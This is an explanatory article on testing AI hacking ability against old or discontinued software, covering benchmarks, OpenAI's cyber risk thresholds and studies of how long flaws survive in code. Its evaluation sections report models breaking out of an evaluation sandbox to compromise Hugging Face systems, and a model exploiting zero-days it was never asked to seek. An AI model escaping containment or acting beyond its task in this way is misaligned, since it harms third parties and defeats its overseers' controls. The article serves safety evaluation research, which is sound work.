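# Retired and deprecated software as a test ground for AI hacking ability

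## Why test AI hacking ability on retired software?

Software makers eventually stop maintaining their products. A company may discontinue a router, replace version 4 of a program with version 5, or advise programmers against using an old component that it will keep shipping for years. Researchers often use such software to test how good an AI system is at hacking. They give the system an old program, ask it to find or exploit a security flaw, and count how often it succeeds. These programs are useful targets because they are real, experts often already know where their flaws are, and breaking them should harm almost nobody. AI developers use the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, or even to keep developing.

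### The basic terms

Suppose a photo viewer reserves space for a 200-character caption but never checks the caption's length. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security. Someone then makes a photo with a 5,000-character caption, and opening it crashes the viewer. That photo is a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real, usually by crashing the program, without doing further harm. An exploit uses the vulnerability to do actual harm, for example a photo that makes the viewer run the attacker's code on the victim's computer. Getting from the crash to the exploit can be most of the work. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark for this step, note that it still gives human experts trouble after decades of research.

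If the viewer's makers don't know about the missing check when someone finds it, the flaw is a zero-day. It becomes a known vulnerability once someone documents it publicly, usually under a number in the shared CVE catalogue. By then the makers have often released a fix, called a patch, but people who haven't installed it remain exposed.

A mitigation is a built-in defence that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. For example, the operating system might change where the viewer's data sits in memory each time the viewer starts, so an attacker can't predict where it will be. The caption check is still missing and the long caption still crashes the viewer, but the exploit may no longer work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that such defences constrain an attacker while the program runs but don't appear in the vulnerable code. The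 same flawed code can therefore be much harder to exploit on a new system than on an old one. Hardened software is current, heavily tested software with its patches installed and its mitigations switched on.

Most of the AI systems in these tests are agents, which are language models with tools that let them read code, run programs, look at the results and try again without a person directing each step.

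### Three kinds of retired target

People use "old software" to mean three different things, and the differences affect who could be harmed and how well a test result applies to software in use today.

End-of-life software is discontinued software that no longer gets security fixes from its maker. An old home router is a typical case, and hackers at the Junkyard contest compete on products of this sort. People may still be using the router, and if an agent finds a zero-day in it, no patch will come, so the flaw stays open for as long as the devices are in use. It is also unclear what a successful attack predicts, because newer models may not share the router's code, and its mitigations, if it has any, date from when it was made. A break-in may therefore reflect an easy target rather than a very capable agent.

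A superseded version is an earlier release of a project that is still maintained, such as last year's build of a video player whose developers have since fixed the flaw being tested. Testing on a superseded version looks safer because the vulnerability is public and a patch exists, so another exploit adds only a little danger, mainly to people who update late. But an agent targeting an old flaw can find a different one that is still present in the latest release, as happened in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark of this type. The main worry about prediction is contamination, the presence of a test's answers in the model's training data, since the model may have read the flaw's public description and patch.

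A deprecated component is a part that its makers advise against using but that may still ship inside supported products. For example, a current office program may keep a reader for a 1990s file format so that people can open their old documents. A vulnerability in such a component affects computers in use today, so a working exploit puts their users at immediate risk. A result on it is probably also more informative than a result on the router, because the code is in current use and the tester can leave today's mitigations on. The product's maker also still issues patches, so a finding can lead to a fix. However, developers may neglect parts they hope to drop, so success against those parts may not carry over to the ones they maintain well.

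Targets that are closer to current software are more informative, but they also tend to be more dangerous. The two don't always go together, since a discontinued product that many people still use could be dangerous but uninformative.

Most AI hacking benchmarks use superseded versions of software. Of the seven that Wang and colleagues compare in the CyberGym paper, four draw on past vulnerabilities in real projects, one mixes real code with invented puzzles, and two consist only of invented puzzles. Testers use old versions largely because a patched flaw gives them a way to check the agent's work. They run the agent's proof of concept on the versions from just before and just after the patch. If the earlier version crashes and the later one doesn't, the agent has hit the right flaw. This comparison isn't possible with a discontinued router, which has no next version. Patched flaws are also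 plentiful. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs and watches for crashes, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects since 2016, and it produces a proof of concept for each.

### The two claims

The argument for testing on retired software depends on two claims. The first is that the tests have predictive validity, meaning that an AI system's results on retired software predict how well it would perform against current software. The second is that the tests endanger nobody.

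Evaluators want to avoid putting users at risk while still predicting how well an AI agent can hack real software. If they test the agent on the newest browser, it may produce working attacks on software that a large part of the world uses. A toy program with a made-up bug avoids that risk, but evaluators would learn rather little from it about the agent's ability to hack browsers.

There is a decent argument that results on retired software predict results on current software. CSET observes that most security flaws discovered in a given year are variants of known patterns, and that entirely new classes of vulnerability are uncommon. If that is right, an agent that recognises a pattern in ten-year-old code has a fair chance of recognising it in this year's code. The argument is weaker for exploitation, because CSET says the difficulty there depends heavily on the target's programming language,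 hardware and mitigations, and on how an attacker can reach it. Results on old targets may therefore predict an agent's ability to find flaws better than its ability to exploit them.

Using old targets does not always make a test safe, because models can attack systems outside it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the models to attack Hugging Face. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies the evaluation as ExploitGym, whose tasks come from past, publicly known flaws.

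### What a test has to predict

"Current software" is vague, and AI developers have had to be more specific. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the levels of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. It focuses on severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical.

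A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks from growing in scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI's later *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High models more concretely, as able to develop working remote zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or to give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants.

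A model reaches Critical if, with no person helping, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many of the hardened critical systems that people rely on. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a goal. The explanation of High already mentions zero-days and well-defended systems, so the two levels seem to differ mostly in breadth and autonomy.

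OpenAI's criterion requires working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, which is far more than most tests on retired targets measure. An exploit for a known vulnerability doesn't meet it, and neither does a proof of concept that only crashes the program. An unpatched release from 2017 with its mitigations switched off doesn't count as a hardened system. A tester who has only old targets must use results on known flaws in weakly defended old code to estimate how well an AI would exploit unknown flaws in strongly defended new code.

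Errors in that argument can do harm in either direction. OpenAI has committed to having safeguards in place before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it also wants safeguards during development, and it has undertaken to halt further development until it has specified them. A test that understates a model's ability could therefore lead the company to release a dangerous model with too little protection, while one that overstates it could stop useful work unnecessarily. OpenAI's framework more or less requires predictive validity, because one of its criteria for tracking a risk closely is that evaluations exist for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

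These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, which appears to be the latest published text as of early December 2026 but may soon be replaced. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite already under way. OpenAI has continued to use the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it restated the Critical wording and said that earlier models had reached only High, but that it could not rule out Critical for its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. It also rated two newer models Critical in a November assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

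### The alternatives

The safest alternative to retired software is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which someone writes a program with a deliberate flaw and hides a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. No one depends on the program, so attacking it puts no one at risk. But Wang and colleagues note in the ExploitGym paper that these programs are relatively small and their flaws synthetic, and the CyberGym paper similarly criticises idealised settings for missing the complexity of real software. The challenges also quickly become less useful as tests as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

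A more realistic test uses a real program or a realistic network with a vulnerability planted by hand. The tester knows the answer, and a freshly planted flaw can't have been in the model's training data. But people plant the flaws they can think of, which may not be the ones that careful developers miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this problem with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that went through a security design review and contained no deliberate way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models with their cyber safeguards off could find a route by themselves, and both Astra models solved the challenge. Building such a network presumably takes far more work than downloading an old release.

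Software in current use provides the most direct test of hacking ability, since a success there needs little extrapolation. A failure is harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether there was a flaw to find. If developers patch the program between two tests, the later model faces a different target, which makes the results harder to compare. Testers must also report any flaw they find privately to those who can fix it before publishing anything, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Retired software is a less direct test, but it still offers real, full-size code, and superseded versions come with a record of known flaws to check results against.

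In practice evaluators combine several kinds of test, as OpenAI did when it assessed Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, since Astra could have memorized old flaws. It therefore assembled 20 high-severity flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all of which had become public between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for, which OpenAI then began disclosing to V8's maintainers. In separate expert-led tests on hardened software, Astra found unknown flaws and built working exploits from them. The published account of those tests describes one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI still had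 to extrapolate.

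## How much code do current versions share with retired ones?

When developers release a new version of a program, they usually keep much of the old code. An AI system that can find a flaw in the old version can also find it in the new one, as long as nobody has fixed it or rewritten the code around it. The more code the two versions share, the stronger the case for using the old one as a test. A lot of old code survives in large open-source projects, though the amount varies widely. Researchers know much less about discontinued commercial products, because the makers rarely let outsiders see the source code.

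### How researchers measure overlap

Most programmers keep their code in a version control system, which records every change and its date. For any line in the current version, the system can show when it was last changed. If that was before the old version's release, the line is probably in both versions. Researchers check every line this way and count the shared ones. The count tends to be a bit low, since renaming a variable makes an old line look new.

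Tracing works badly when code moves between projects. The receiving project's records of the code begin on the day someone copied it in, so ten-year-old code can look brand new. Researchers can instead take a fingerprint of, say, a vulnerable function and search for it in other programs. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how these tools have developed. Early ones compared the text of the code, which is fast but misses many edited copies. Later ones compare the code's structure or data flow and can recognise a copy after some rewriting.

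Even with a perfect count, the percentage of shared code depends on which version you measure it against. Suppose an old version has 100,000 lines, the new version has 300,000, and 60,000 of the old lines remain in the new one. Then the new version keeps 60% of the old code, and that code makes up 20% of the new version.

The 60% matters more for judging whether a flaw in the old version also threatens users of the new one. If flaws are spread evenly through the code, about 60% of those an AI system found in the old version would still be in the new one. For predicting how the system would do against the new version, the 20% is probably more important, because the other 240,000 lines weren't in the test. Those lines may be harder to attack, for example because the developers wrote them in a safer programming language.

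Flaws aren't spread evenly through code, and a change elsewhere in the program may have made a surviving line harmless. So neither percentage converts directly into a share of flaws, and researchers have had to study the flaws themselves.

### Old flaws in Firefox

Nguyen (2014), in *Empirical Methods for Evaluating Vulnerability Models*, examined six versions of the Firefox browser, from 1.0 to 3.6, when its maker, Mozilla, supported only the last two. He traced the code from version to version and collected 335 Mozilla security advisories. He then looked up the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that lists the versions each known vulnerability affects. He took each flaw's earliest listed version as the one where it began.

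Nguyen estimated that about 40% of a new release was old code that attackers had already had more than six months to study. This is a share of the new version, like the 20% in the example above.

Nguyen also weighted the surviving code by the number of people running it. By 2010 only a small fraction of Firefox users still had version 1.0, but the amount of version 1.0 code in use had hardly fallen, because people were running it inside later versions. Even the small fractions who stayed on unsupported versions amounted to millions of people, which Nguyen compared to everyone you meet in Belgium still using Firefox 1.0.

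Many flaws in old Firefox versions were found only after Mozilla had stopped supporting those versions. Nguyen calls these after-life vulnerabilities. Typically, someone found a flaw in a supported version and Mozilla fixed it there, but the NVD listed older versions as affected too, and those never got the fix. Of the 378 flaws that the NVD listed for Firefox 1.0, 228 (60%) emerged after support ended. The share was 41% for version 1.5, 25% for 2.0 and 16% for 3.0, which had been out of support for the shortest time. Old flaws also seemed common in the newest release, version 3.6, where 61 of the 137 listed flaws supposedly went back to 1.0. Averaged over the versions, 51% of flaws supposedly did.

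Those numbers depend on the NVD's lists, and Nguyen later checked the lists and found that many entries were wrong. If the numbers were right, they would be strong evidence that an old browser and its successor share many weaknesses.

He checked about 9,800 entries, each pairing a flaw with one of 33 major versions of Firefox or Chrome. For each flaw, he looked for the fix, noted which lines it had removed or altered, and searched for those lines in all 33 versions. If a version contained none of them, he classed the entry as spurious. On average, this applied to 31% of a Firefox version's entries and 36% of a Chrome version's. Firefox 1.0 had the highest share of spurious entries, at 49%. Tracing supported another 33% of its entries and was inconclusive for the rest.

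The NVD's analysts told Nguyen that they use written descriptions to decide which versions a flaw affects, and don't test the versions themselves. If a description reads "version X and before", they mark every earlier version as vulnerable.

Once Nguyen had removed the spurious entries, flaws from the first version were no longer a majority in either browser, so the 51% figure is no longer supported. The count of 228 after-life flaws in Firefox 1.0 is probably too high as well, since it comes from the same lists. The finding that Firefox kept a lot of old code is more reliable, because it comes from Mozilla's own records of changes.

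Nguyen regards his error rates as minimums because his method gave the NVD the benefit of the doubt. For example, when a fix only added lines, he had no deleted lines to search for, so he accepted the entry if the version contained the file at all, even though the version might not have the flaw. However, searching for exact lines can also miss the flaw in a version where programmers made the same mistake in slightly different code, so the true rates could be somewhat lower.

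### How long flaws survive

Another approach is to measure vulnerability lifetime, the time from when a flaw enters the code to when it is fixed. If a flaw has been in the code for ten years, most releases from those years contain it, so long lifetimes mean that old and new releases share flaws.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated vulnerability lifetimes in 11 open-source projects, using 5,914 known vulnerabilities that they could match to a fix. The date of the original mistake is harder to find than the date of the fix, so they estimated it. They traced the lines in and around each fix back to the changes that last touched them, then averaged the dates of those changes, weighting each date by the number of lines. For instance, if three lines date from 2010 and one from 2014, the estimate is 2011.

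People had already worked out by hand when 1,171 flaws entered the code. The method overestimated the lifetimes of these flaws by 117 days on average. Its estimates for single flaws were often wrong by years, so Alexopoulos and colleagues used only averages over at least 20 flaws. The table gives their results, converted from days to years.

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
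|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Network traffic recorder | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PHP | Programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PostgreSQL | Database | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Apache HTTP Server | Web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark | Network traffic analyser | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| QEMU | Computer emulator | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
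| Firefox | Browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| FFmpeg | Audio and video software | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Chromium | Browser code behind Chrome | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| All flaws together | | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The flaws' lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve. Each year, developers fix about the same fraction of the remaining flaws, however old those flaws are. If the average lifetime is L years, the share of flaws still present after t years is about e^(−t/L).

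These averages give a rough idea of how well an old release can stand in for a new one. If a release from five years ago contained 100 flaws, about 30 would still be in today's code at the overall average of 4.1 years, about 50 at OpenSSL's average, and only about 9 at Chromium's. An old OpenSSL release should therefore be a much better stand-in for the current version than an old Chromium release. This is a problem for evaluators because browsers are among the hardened targets they most want to make predictions about.

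These numbers cover only flaws that somebody found and fixed. Including flaws that nobody has found yet would raise the share that survives, while including those that developers unknowingly removed when rewriting code would lower it. All 11 projects are open-source and written mainly in C and C++, so the averages may not apply to other software, such as that in a discontinued router.

Other studies have found different lifetimes using different definitions. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, report a median of 4.18 years for encryption libraries, well below the 6.9 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues give for OpenSSL. But the 4.18-year figure covers several libraries and is counted from the release of the first affected version to the release of the patched one, since attackers can't use a flaw before its release. The abstract of *The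 Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports only that half of the flaws studied went unfixed for more than a year.

Old code and old flaws survive at different rates. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that flaws were younger on average than the code as a whole in Firefox, Chromium, Linux and the Apache server. This fits with Firefox having kept more old code than old flaws. It also fits with what Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, that both programs become less vulnerable with age.

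### Decades-old flaws that AI systems have found

The data on flaw lifetimes from Alexopoulos and colleagues end in 2020. Since then, AI systems have found flaws in current software that are far older than the average lifetimes in the table.

On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve zero-days, all found by an AI system from the company AISLE. Three had been in the code since 1998–2000. One of the twelve was older than OpenSSL and came from its 1990s predecessor, SSLeay. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE as saying that teams including Google's had audited this code for over two decades and that automated testing had used millions of hours of computing time.

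A similar case involves EDK II, an open-source project that underlies most server firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that the company found with an internal research model. Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026) reports that the faulty code dates from April 2008 and was in every release until the fix. Maintainers revised the code four times during that period. Google's AI found the same flaw in May 2026, about four months before Anthropic's did, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). Early reports put the flaw's age at 16 years, so a flaw can be hard to date even when many people are examining it.

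The oldest flaws were in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other large scientific instruments. An autonomous AI system called Cipher found four that were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old. It started with no knowledge of EPICS and took three hours and 49 minutes, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in The IT Nerd's *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (2026).

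InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used the company's coding agent to find a flaw that had been in Linux since 2003. Anthropic has also reported that many of the flaws its Mythos Preview model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

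These cases prove that some flaws in current software are also in very old versions. If someone had given the same AI system an EDK II release from 2010, the flaw would have been there to find. But the cases are a poor guide to how common such flaws are. Journalists would rather write about a 31-year-old flaw than one from last spring, and companies have the same incentive when they choose which finds to publicise. Old flaws that developers removed years ago don't appear in these stories. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Estimating how many flaws current and retired versions share would require the ages of all of them.

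OpenSSL is the most useful of these cases because AISLE gave the total number of flaws as well as the striking examples. Three of the twelve flaws (25%) were more than 25 years old. If OpenSSL's flaws followed the exponential curve above, only about 3% would last that long. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, because twelve flaws is a small sample, the curve fits badly beyond about 14 years, and OpenSSL was not yet 25 years old when the lifetime data ended. Still, it may mean that AI systems find older flaws than people do. If so, old and new versions would share more flaws that AI can find than the past averages suggest.

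### Errors in the lists of affected versions

Looking up whether a flaw affects both an old and a new version is simple but risky, as Nguyen's check shows. Blessing and colleagues found other kinds of errors when they reviewed several hundred vulnerabilities by hand. Some entries listed no affected versions. A significant percentage listed only one, which was almost always a mistake, because whoever filed the report had named only the version that was current at the time. Other entries listed every version ever released, which was also almost always wrong.

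These mistakes distort the apparent overlap in opposite directions. An entry that lists every version makes old and new software look more alike than they are, while an entry that lists only one version hides flaws they share. The errors may partly cancel out in a large dataset, but there is no particular reason to expect them to balance. Blessing and colleagues trusted the published version lists of only four of the systems they considered.

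Automated tools don't yet solve the problem of identifying which versions a vulnerability affects. Chen and colleagues tested 12 of them on 1,128 vulnerabilities in nine open-source projects. Six trace lines of code through a project's history, and six search for matching code. To establish the correct answers, two experts worked out the affected versions by hand, at about half an hour per vulnerability, and a third settled disagreements.

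No tool produced the exact list of affected versions for more than 45% of the flaws. Combining tools helped, but accuracy stayed below 60%. This standard is harsh because the average flaw affected about 50 versions and a single mistake counted as a failure. The tools did better when judged version by version. The method of Alexopoulos and colleagues found 76% of the vulnerable versions, and 79% of the versions it marked as vulnerable were correct. For ReDeBug, one of the matching tools, about 90% of the marked versions were correct, but it found only 61% of the vulnerable ones.

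Fixes that only add code are especially hard to work with because they remove no lines to trace or match. About a fifth of the fixes in the benchmark were of this kind. A missing check, like the one in the photo viewer described earlier, often needs this kind of fix.

The most dependable method is to run a proof of concept on each version and see whether it works. Chen and colleagues describe this as highly precise, but often nobody has a proof of concept, and a fifteen-year-old version can be hard to build and start.

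## Does older software contain more vulnerabilities?

Old code in a project that people still maintain usually has fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, because developers have had years to find and fix them. But an old release that nobody maintains keeps the flaws it had when its developers stopped fixing it, so it may well have more per line than the current version. This matters for AI tests because an agent that searches software with many flaws will find a lot of them even if it isn't especially skilled.

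### Counting flaws per thousand lines

Researchers compare programs of different sizes by their vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a program contains, so researchers count the known ones. A program with 200,000 lines and 20 known vulnerabilities has a density of 0.1 per thousand lines.

Published vulnerability densities vary widely. Blessing and colleagues found that OpenSSL gained about one CVE-numbered vulnerability for every thousand lines its developers added. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reported an average of 0.0066 per thousand lines for the operating system OpenBSD, about 150 times lower. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, which probably explains only part of the difference. OpenSSL is an encryption library that many people search for flaws, while the OpenBSD figure covers a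 whole operating system, including its windowing system and a web server. Ozment and Schechter suspected that security code attracts extra attention. In their study, the new code with the highest density, at 0.033, came in the version that added OpenSSL.

A low density can therefore mean that the code is good or that few people have looked at it.

### How much the count depends on effort

Old code can look much safer than it is, as OpenSSL's history shows. In April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, an OpenSSL vulnerability that let attackers steal private keys and passwords from web servers. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, compared the project before and after. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations, and people reported 66 vulnerabilities in roughly sixteen years. Afterwards,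 donors paid for full-time developers and a code audit, and people reported 110 vulnerabilities in five years. Of the 91 reported from 2014 to 2016, only five were in code written after Heartbleed.

Walden's figures also suggest that many vulnerabilities go unrecorded once support ends. OpenSSL 0.9.7, last updated in February 2007, has 9 recorded vulnerabilities. Version 0.9.8 is only about a fifth larger but has 103. The project kept updating 0.9.8 until December 2015, so it was still supported when the intense search began. Some of the 103 flaws were probably new in that version, but one release is unlikely to have made OpenSSL ten times as flawed. Many of them were probably in 0.9.7 too, but nobody recorded them there.

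Nguyen found the opposite error in the NVD, whose analysts often listed old versions as vulnerable when they didn't have the flaw. An old release can therefore appear to have fewer or more vulnerabilities than it actually has, depending on which records are used.

Other records have similar gaps. Debian, an operating system based on Linux, tracks open security issues only for its three latest releases, according to *Uncovering and Mitigating the Impact of Frozen Package Versions for Fixed-Release Linux* (2024). Ozment and Schechter left out flaws that affected old versions of OpenBSD but not the version current at the time. Attention doesn't always fall when support ends, though, and people have kept finding flaws in discontinued routers.

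Better tools can also raise the known vulnerability density of code that hasn't changed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the company fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, during an effort to search its browser with AI models, up from 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview identified 271 of them, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. The bugs fixed during this effort included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. A density calculated in 2025 would have left out both, and Mozilla says it still hasn't found every bug.

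Vulnerability reports have risen across the industry. In *SoK*, a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. From July to October 2026, monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times their 2025 level.

Most of that increase followed the overall rise in reports, and few records name the tool that found the flaw, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Outside the Linux kernel, only 2–3% of records include an age. But in the code that Lbath and colleagues could date, they saw no sign that flaws were running out, so old software evidently had many more vulnerabilities than the records showed.

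### Does fixing flaws make old code safer?

Every correct fix removes a flaw, but if the code contains enough flaws, removing a few hundred may make no noticeable difference. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that this might be the case. He looked at how often people found vulnerabilities in four operating systems and couldn't rule out that the rate stayed constant over long periods. Only one of the four, a version of Red Hat Linux, showed a decline, and there were other possible explanations for it.

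Ozment and Schechter answered him with more precise data. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They followed the system through fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting from version 2.3, released in May 1998. For each of 140 vulnerabilities, they examined the source code by hand to work out which version had introduced it.

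Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the original code of version 2.3. That code still made up at least 61% of the system at the end of the study, so its share of the flaws roughly matched its share of the code. But reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the gaps between reports and estimated that the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. They also estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws.

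The OpenBSD study couldn't measure how much effort people put into finding vulnerabilities, so reports could have fallen because people lost interest in the old code, even if it was no safer. Its 68% figure also comes from the only one of seven models that fitted the data acceptably, and OpenBSD is not typical software. *M-STAR* (2018), which covers the much larger collection of software in Debian, found a fairly stable rate of vulnerabilities with signs of an increase, and concluded that "the more we look - the more we find".

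Shi and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, from 1998 to 2020, and added Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities for OpenBSD and 1,630 for Firefox. For each release, they calculated the vulnerability density of all the code, the code inherited from the previous release, and the newly added code.

The overall density fell with almost every OpenBSD release, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. The density in inherited code also fell, but the density in newly added code showed no clear trend, so Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The improvement seems to come from repairing old code.

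Part of the decline is probably an illusion, because people had twenty years to find flaws in a release from 2000 but only one year for a release from 2019. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their latest releases may have more flaws than the data show. Ozment and Schechter's comparison of 58 reports with 28 avoids this problem because it follows the same original code through two periods of equal length. Their result could still be misleading if people had stopped looking for flaws. But the two studies support each other reasonably well, since they have different weaknesses and both point to old code becoming safer.

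Shi and colleagues also found that Firefox had nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD for most of each project's first nine years. They compared the two over the same span of their lives so that neither had the advantage of age. The gap was similar for flaws that were present at a given moment but discovered only later, which averaged about 0.046 per thousand lines in Firefox and 0.004 in OpenBSD.

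The true gap may be smaller. Many more people use Firefox, so researchers and attackers have more reason to search it for flaws. Shi and colleagues also counted each entry in Mozilla's bug tracker separately, but when one OpenBSD patch fixed several flaws, they counted them as one because they couldn't tell them apart. Even so, the choice of program could easily affect a test result as much as the program's age.

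### Android and the age of code

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) estimates that five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 3.4 to 7.4 times lower than new code.

These numbers are calculated from the exponential curve that flaw lifetimes roughly follow. With the 4.1-year average from Alexopoulos and colleagues, five-year-old code should have e^(5/4.1), or 3.4, times fewer flaws than new code. The higher figure, 7.4, uses lifetimes from Android and Chromium and implies an average of about 2.5 years. Google had also observed directly in 2021 that memory-safety bugs in Android were less dense in older code.

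The calculation works only if programmers made mistakes at about the same rate five years ago as they do now. Some evidence suggests they did. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, ran the same automated checker on every change to several thousand open-source projects over five years for *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). A line of code written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. Because the checker treated every year alike, this comparison doesn't depend on how hard people had searched for vulnerabilities. However, it counts the checker's warnings, many of which may not be real vulnerabilities.

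A change of programming language can matter much more than age. Memory-safety flaws arise when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, as the photo viewer did with its long caption. This mistake is easy to make in C and C++, while newer languages such as Rust prevent most cases. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in these newer languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they have since dropped below 20%. Google attributes the fall to both the new languages and the ageing of the C and C++ code.

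Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about one of these flaws per thousand lines. For Rust, he estimates 0.0002 per thousand lines. The Rust estimate is based on about five million lines of code with a single flaw, which Google caught before release. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is so large that the imprecision hardly matters. Old C++ code may be safer than new C++ code but still much more dangerous than new Rust code. An old Android release is therefore probably an easier target than a new one, since it has more unfixed flaws and less Rust.

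### The honeymoon after a release

Users report ordinary bugs fastest just after release, which fits the idea that code is most dangerous when new and gets safer as developers fix it. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that vulnerabilities often don't follow this pattern.

Clark and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and servers. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the time between the first and the second. The first wait was longer in 431 releases, or 62%. If people found flaws at random and at a steady rate, this would happen about half the time. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. They call the period before the first reported vulnerability the honeymoon.

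Clark and colleagues think the honeymoon happens because attackers need time to learn a new program. One piece of evidence is that the honeymoon seems to be shorter when a release reuses code that attackers already know. Of the first flaws found in each release, 77% also affected earlier versions. When the first flaw was new to the release, the ratio of the two waits was almost twice as high as when it was inherited. The researchers also point to Windows XP. People found 28 vulnerabilities in its first year, but 119 in the year after its successor, Vista, came out, when XP was six years old.

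Some releases shipped with flaws already known from earlier versions. When Clark and colleagues included these, the median ratio fell to 1.0, which means that the typical release had no honeymoon. The 77% figure may also be too high because it relies partly on the NVD's lists of affected versions, although the team corrected more than 3,000 entries by hand. Their data end in 2008 and so describe human attackers. An AI agent may need much less time to learn an unfamiliar program, so the honeymoon could be shorter now.

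### How both findings can be true

The OpenBSD and Android studies are about how many flaws the code contains, while Clark and colleagues measured how quickly people find them. That speed depends on the number of flaws left and on how likely people are to find each one.

Suppose a new program has 100 flaws, and each has a 1% chance of being discovered in any month because attackers don't know the code yet. People will find about one flaw a month. A few years later, developers have fixed 60 of the flaws, but attackers know the code well, so each remaining flaw has a 5% chance of being discovered in any month. People now find about two a month, even though only 40 remain. In the long run, familiarity makes the code safer, because developers can fix the flaws that people report.

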